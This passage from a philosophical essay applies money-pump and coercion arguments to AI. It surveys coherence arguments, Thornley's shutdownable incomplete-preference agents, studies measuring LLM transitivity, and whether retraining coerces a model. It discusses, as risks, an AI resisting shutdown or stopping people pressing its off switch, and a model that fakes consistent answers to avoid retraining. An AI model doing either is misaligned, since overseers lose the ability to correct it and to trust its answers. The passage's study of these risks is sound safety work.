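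Suppose the extorter orders the pizza customer to rank pineapple first. The customer gives in and changes his ranking, but he writes down what he used to prefer and why he changed it. Once the extorter can no longer hurt him, he reconsiders. If he keeps the new ranking, he has affirmed it.

Going back would be less attractive for the customer than for North Ocean. Cancelling the price increase would have restored a sound contract, but returning to his old preferences would restore the cycle and let others money-pump him again. He may prefer to keep his preferences coherent and reconsider only which pizza he ranks first.

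The pizza customer should also be slower than Mocatta to treat his own silence as acceptance. A shipbuilder needs to know whether it can keep the money it has received, so it is reasonable to expect its customers to complain promptly. The extorter has no comparable interest in the customer's taste in pizza. After eight months of ordering pineapple, the customer may have said nothing only because he has got used to it. He therefore needs to set a date for reconsidering, since North Ocean's experience suggests that reserving his rights will achieve little if he then carries on as if nothing had happened.

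Reconsidering carries the risk that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe. An extorter who expects the customer to change back may carry out his threat or never leave. But the same expectation will deter people who threaten for profit. A tea merchant won't spend $5 on a threat if he expects the customer to reconsider before he has earned that much from her. Being known to reconsider works rather like a policy of refusing, though both fail against someone who will punish her regardless.

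The professor can reconsider too, although the dean never threatened him. North Ocean had to prove duress because Hyundai otherwise had a contractual right to the money. Nobody has a right to the professor's preferences, so he doesn't need a legal ground for changing them again. The pressure matters to him because it is a reason to doubt that he chose the new preferences on their merits.

### When the preferences that judge have changed

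In 1975 North Ocean still preferred to pay less for its ship, so it could judge the deal by the same standard as in 1973. The tea customer can't judge her change by her old standard, because she now prefers Bancha and would regard going back to Assam as a loss. Her endorsement of the new ranking is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

In an ordinary contract case, the victim is free to act on its original interests once the pressure ends, but pressure that changes what someone wants can continue to affect their choices after the threat is gone. The shipbuilding case would be similar if Hyundai's threat had also made North Ocean's directors want to pay the extra 10%. They would have kept paying willingly long after delivery, and a judge who looked only at their conduct would have been sure that they had affirmed the price.

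How much this matters depends on how far the change went. A customer who has reversed one preference between two teas can still check the new ranking against her liking for malty drinks, her views about money and her dislike of taking orders. If the extorter had also made her value obedience, as in Friedman's example of the wife who wishes she had no disobedient preferences, we would learn very little from her affirming the new ranking.

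She could keep the repair only if she can defend it with reasons that she accepted before the threat and still accepts now. Her liking for malty drinks would count, and so would a long-standing wish to drink less Assam. This would be fairer than judging the repair by her old preferences, which she noted down before the change. Any repair would have conflicted with them, even one that corrected a real mistake, and because they formed a cycle, they don't support a single answer.

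This standard is stricter than affirmation in contract law, and some good changes would fail it. A boy whose parents make him practise the piano, under threat of losing his pocket money, may grow up to love music for reasons he could not have understood at eight. It would be strange to tell him at forty that his love of music is still only provisional, because he learned those reasons by playing and listening, and the threat only kept him at the piano. The tea customer can support her preference for Bancha in a similar way if she finds something in the tea that she likes, but not if she can point only to the money she stopped losing.

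## AI systems expected to become coherent because others exploit them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came up with the pizza customer, writes mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. He and others have used money pumps to argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will have coherent preferences, because a system without them would keep losing things it values. This is a prediction, whereas Gustafsson argues that rational agents ought to have coherent preferences.

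If an agent's preferences satisfy all the standard axioms, it acts as though it maximised expected utility. That is, it acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Many people who work on AI safety care whether AI systems become coherent because they fear that a powerful system of this kind would gather resources and resist anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goals.

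The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro seems to have made the argument first. He claimed in 2007 that any system that doesn't maximise expected utility has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. He was writing about self-improving systems, which could look for these weaknesses and remove them. Yudkowsky argues that if a capable system's plans waste nothing, an observer can describe it as maximising some utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines a simple version of the argument and notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced.

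### Who changes the preferences

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that an argument can't change a system by itself, so someone or something has to do it. She sees three main routes: the system may reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or it may lose out to coherent rivals.

Her example of the first route is Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and later saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. If Assistant-Bot wants its user to have money, it has a reason to repair its own preferences by changing how it weighs such offers, as the professor could have done.

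But Assistant-Bot loses its user's money, whereas the dean took the professor's own. The user and the company that built Assistant-Bot both have a reason to fix it, even if it doesn't care about the user's money. On this second route, the makers change the system. They can do so without noticing any inconsistency, because training that rewards success tends to remove habits that waste money.

On the third route, competition removes the less coherent systems. Suppose one shopping assistant wastes $1 in every $100 and a rival wastes nothing. Customers move to the rival, and the company withdraws the first assistant. The systems still in use are now more coherent on average, although no system has changed its preferences, either by rational choice or under coercion.

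### When a system would repair itself

Grace was also the main author of AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which sets out roughly what has to be true before a system will repair itself without outside help:

- The system can detect the inconsistency. Assistant-Bot would have to compare its first deal with its last, not just each deal with the one before.
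- The likely loss is large enough to deserve attention. A dollar a week may not be.
- The prospect of loss moves it to become coherent. It might instead conclude that the loss is fine because it approved of every step, as the sceptic suggested to the professor.
- It can alter its own preferences. A language model in ordinary use can't rewrite its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds.

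AI Impacts concludes that some pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and she isn't sure that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

The makers face fewer obstacles, since they can test a system and retrain it, but they may want something other than coherence. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 on a Tuesday because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its preferences may be coherent, but you still have a reason to change them because they differ from yours. You would have much the same reason if they were cyclic.

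The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that coherence predicts nothing about behaviour, because people can describe any behaviour as coherent, as the tea customer might describe her trades. Even a robot twitching on the floor may want exactly those twitches. Grace replies that what matters is what the system actually prefers. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One is enjoying the time together, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

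Grace expects an AI system that reforms its preferences to keep them close to what they were. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, it may settle on twelve, but it is unlikely to develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. That is a reasonable guess when nobody is steering the outcome. But the tea merchant could lead his customer to any of three rankings through his prices alone, and someone who trades with an AI system might steer its preferences in the same way.

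### Preferences with gaps

The main objection to the prediction is that an agent can be safe from exploitation without being fully coherent. Coherence requires completeness as well as transitivity. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and incomplete if it can't rank some pair even as equal.

Improving one option slightly can distinguish such a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent. Someone who can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo will probably still be undecided if the Lisbon salary goes up by a dollar.

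An agent with incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped. Suppose A+ is a slightly better version of A, and the agent can't compare B with either. The agent starts with A+. A trader offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it does, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+, which it prefers.

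This agent's preferences only allow the trades, whereas the professor's pushed him into every one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley blocks the pump with a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A+ for B, the rule forbids it to take A, so it keeps B. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't think B is worse than A+.

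The rule also never makes such an agent act against its preferences, as long as its preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the rule forbids A and leaves only B, but the agent prefers A to B. Then

A+ ≻ A ≻ B,

so B is worse than A+ as well. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both A and B were worse than what it had, and would have kept A+.

Gustafsson would reject the rule because it makes the right choice depend on options the agent has already turned down. But the agent does not seem to do anything wrong. Unlike a resolute professor, it avoids the loss without ever choosing something it likes less.

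The rule won't help the pizza customer. By swapping mushroom for pineapple, he has turned down mushroom, which he prefers to onion. The rule therefore forbids him to take onion, even though he prefers it to the pineapple he now has. So the objection leaves the pressure against cycles in place. It counts only against the claim that exploitation also pushes agents without cycles to become able to compare all their options.

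### Whether the gaps last

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents a formal rule that keeps an agent with incomplete preferences from being exploited. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss and if, when they leave it free to choose, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks any that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that following this rule makes an agent invulnerable whether it replans at every step, reasons backwards from its later choices or sticks to its first plan. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent reasons backwards. The agent's preferences don't have to be fully transitive, but they can't form a cycle that contains a strict preference.

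The dispute matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to build systems that will let people switch them off. Roughly, a system that can't compare being switched off with staying on has no reason to give anything up to bring about either. If avoiding exploitation gradually filled the gap, the system might acquire such a reason.

Petersen argues that the gaps in an agent's preferences won't all close. If no new options appear, the agent's choice among the acceptable ones stays as arbitrary as it was. If options appear that the agent had never thought of, some gaps may close in practice. But if the options fall into three groups and the agent can compare options only within a group, there will always be at least three options among which its choice is arbitrary.

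A commenter on Petersen's article replies that the rule still makes the agent behave coherently, because the agent picks a plan at the beginning and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It might choose a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, and then stop anyone who tried. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer water. This is a good answer to the question of what the agent prefers, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs to change the agent's course after it has chosen a plan.

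John Wentworth and David Lorell go further in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that incomplete preferences do lead an agent to pass up something better. They treat the agent as a committee whose members can veto trades. To take an invented example, one member cares about speed and the other about safety. Half of the offers they receive cost speed 1 point and gain safety 3, and the other half do the reverse. If each member vetoes whatever hurts it, nothing changes. If they agree in advance to accept both kinds, each gains on average

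(3 − 1)/2 = 1 point per offer.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent that keeps making such improvements will almost certainly lose its serious gaps. But an agent that uses Petersen's rule and can foresee both kinds of offer would choose the same policy, since both members prefer it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether this policy counts as a new preference between speed and safety.

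The defence of gaps is weakest when an agent lacks foresight. An agent that didn't know what was coming might turn down both A+ and a slightly better version of B, hoping for something else, and later have to choose between A and B. Either choice would then break Thornley's rule. Petersen correctly answers that this kind of ignorance also harms agents with complete preferences. Still, an agent that can put a fixed value on each option doesn't have to remember what it has refused, so it may be easier to build.

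### Constraints that no price can outweigh

Some agents can compare all their options without maximising expected utility. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. The agent compares its options by how badly each is expected to violate its duties, rounding so that very small risks count as zero. It breaks ties by expected value.

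In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, and not pulling it will let many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will have no effect. Suppose a 1% risk of killing counts as zero. Ronnie should then pull the trigger because he might save lives. But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid it, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her.

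So he should refrain whichever chamber is loaded, but pull the trigger as long as he doesn't know. This violates the axiom about mixing lotteries that McClennen thought people could safely drop. According to Barrington, this doesn't make agents like Ronnie irrational, and their environment doesn't pressure them to become maximisers of expected value. This is plausible for ordinary money pumps. At any moment, such an agent ranks its options by one number and then by another. That ranking can't produce a cycle, and nobody can pay the agent to break the constraint.

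But Ronnie might pay to avoid information. If he looked into the revolver, he would put it down whether or not it was loaded. By his present standards that is worse than pulling the trigger, so someone could charge him to keep the revolver closed. The constraint could also be a competitive disadvantage. A system that won't break the law may lose business to one that will, even though nobody can exploit the law-abiding system. Whether it keeps the constraint would then depend largely on whether its makers and the authorities want it to.

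### How inconsistent current systems are

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models have cyclic preferences. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested several of Meta's Llama models with five sets of gambles and six ways of asking about them, giving 30 tests per model. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the study used two statistical versions of transitivity. The first requires that a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C also usually choose A over C. The second requires every answer to come from some transitive ranking, though the ranking can vary between answers. The study counted a failure when the evidence against a version was stronger than about 3 to 1. It found only 11 failures, 7 of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

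Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter. Whenever a model chose a over b and b over c, the researchers checked whether it also chose a over c. The score is the share of these chains in which it did, so choosing at random would score about 0.5. Four models scored 1.000, seven scored between 0.957 and 0.994, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, which means that about one chain in seven formed a cycle. The paper's text wrongly gives 0.957 as the lowest score. The Haiku figure may rest on few chains, because the researchers limited some sets of questions to save money.

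The twelve models answer without reasoning first, so their scores are weak evidence about the most capable systems of 2026. The scores probably also understate how exploitable the twelve models are. Given two identical investments, most of the models strongly favoured one position on the list. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by asking the questions in both orders and combining the answers, but an exploiter would choose whichever order suited him. The bias appears mainly when the options are almost equal, so he could gain only a little on each trade, but an agent may make thousands of trades a day.

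*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measures inconsistent predictions instead of preferences. It defines a model as coherent if its present prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose a model gives rain a 50% chance, but expects that after receiving a weather report it will be equally likely to predict 60% or 90%. Those average 75%, so it should already predict 75%.

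The size of the discrepancy is D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the present prediction and the expected later one give to any event. Here D = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Reason and colleagues show that a bookmaker who knows about the discrepancy can offer bets that the model considers fair and that guarantee it a loss. Under their betting rules, which limit how much the model can owe, the largest share of its wealth that he can be sure of taking is

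D/(1 + D) = 0.25/1.25 = 20%.

A discrepancy of 0.01 would let a bookmaker take at most about 1%, but no one took anything from the models in the study. Reason and colleagues also found that how much a model loses in practice from such incoherence depends mainly on its accuracy. Making its predictions consistent removes the bookmaker's profit but doesn't necessarily make the predictions more accurate.

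### Training a model against a trader

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest to an experiment in which someone exploits an AI system until it changes, though it concerns beliefs rather than preferences. Suppose a model gives a statement a 70% probability and its negation 50%. A trader can sell the model a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true for 70 cents, and one that pays $1 if it is false for 50 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way, making 20 cents. Dragonevskiy calculated profits like these while training a small language model and used them as a penalty.

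Before training, the median profit on such pairs was 0.237 per bet, so the model's two probabilities typically added up to about 47 percentage points more or less than 100%. Four runs of ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers about facts, increased the profit to 0.331 on average. Four runs that also penalised the model for the trader's profit reduced it to 0.003.

In half of the penalised runs, however, the model's probabilities no longer reflected the facts. The model could avoid exploitation by giving everything a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but not with the facts. Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty, for being wrong about statements known to be true or false. Over ten runs the trader's profit fell to 0.0015, and the model answered 84.8% of factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% after ordinary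 training. Part of the fall in profit came from the second penalty, which on its own reduced the profit from 0.282 to 0.118.

The trader was still needed for a different inconsistency. The model often gave the same statement different probabilities when asked in Russian and in English. The penalty for errors did not narrow this gap, but adding the trader cut the profit that could be made from it by nearly two-thirds compared with ordinary training. With a larger model, one run in four still collapsed. These results come from one researcher's preprint, and they support what the laboratory experiments with people suggested, which is that losses to a pumper can make answers consistent without making them correct.

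The training procedure changed the model's weights to lower a number, which makes this a case of Grace's second route. The model had no money to lose and did not decide to reform. None of these four studies tested whether an AI agent changes its own preferences after making losing trades or being threatened. A direct test of self-repair may not exist yet. As with human subjects, the test would have to continue after the money pump stopped, and it would need an agent that remembers its losses and can act on them.

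### Whether developers coerce a system by training it

One could say that developers coerce a system when they train an inconsistency away, since they have all the power and it has no say. But most accounts of coercion require the coercer to work through the victim's will. In ordinary training, developers change the weights directly instead of making a proposal the model could comply with. Early in training, the model may not even have settled preferences to override. Developers also have a legitimate interest in the result, because any money Assistant-Bot wastes is the user's.

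The case for calling it coercion to retrain a model starts from Anderson's account, which looks at the coercer's power and allows force to count as coercion. A robbery victim can refuse and take the consequences, whereas a model can't refuse to have its weights changed. It would be odd if taking away the last chance of refusal made the treatment less objectionable. If the model had preferences and would have resisted losing them, historical accounts of autonomy such as Christman's would also give reason to doubt that the new ones were its own. This argument depends on whether models have preferences in a sense that matters morally, which stable choices between investments don't establish.

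The first answer fits the usual meaning of "coercion" better, but it is only a limited defence of the developers. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient without permission doesn't coerce her on Nozick's account, but he may still wrong her. If models can be wronged in this way, it would be better to ask about consent than about threats.

It also matters what the developers put in place of the inconsistency. Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards two different attitudes to risk, and its choices matched both targets closely. They score an investment by

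V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ measures the risk and β is how much the investor dislikes risk. Take one investment with a return of 8 and a risk of 20, and another with a return of 10 and a risk of 40. With their lower target, β = 0.0001, the first scores 7.95 and the second 9.83, so the model should take the riskier one. With their higher target, β = 0.0045, the scores are 5.91 and 2.35, and it should take the safer one. Both attitudes are coherent, so a developer who says that training only made the model consistent has left out the choice between them.

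Training can involve a real threat if the model knows about it. Suppose developers tell a model that they will retrain it unless its answers become consistent, and it would rather stay as it is. The model might then give consistent but insincere answers, as Lichtenstein's student could have done. The developers would see no need to retrain it, and its preferences would not change. They could check for this by comparing the model's answers when it believes they determine whether it is retrained with its answers when it believes they have no consequences.
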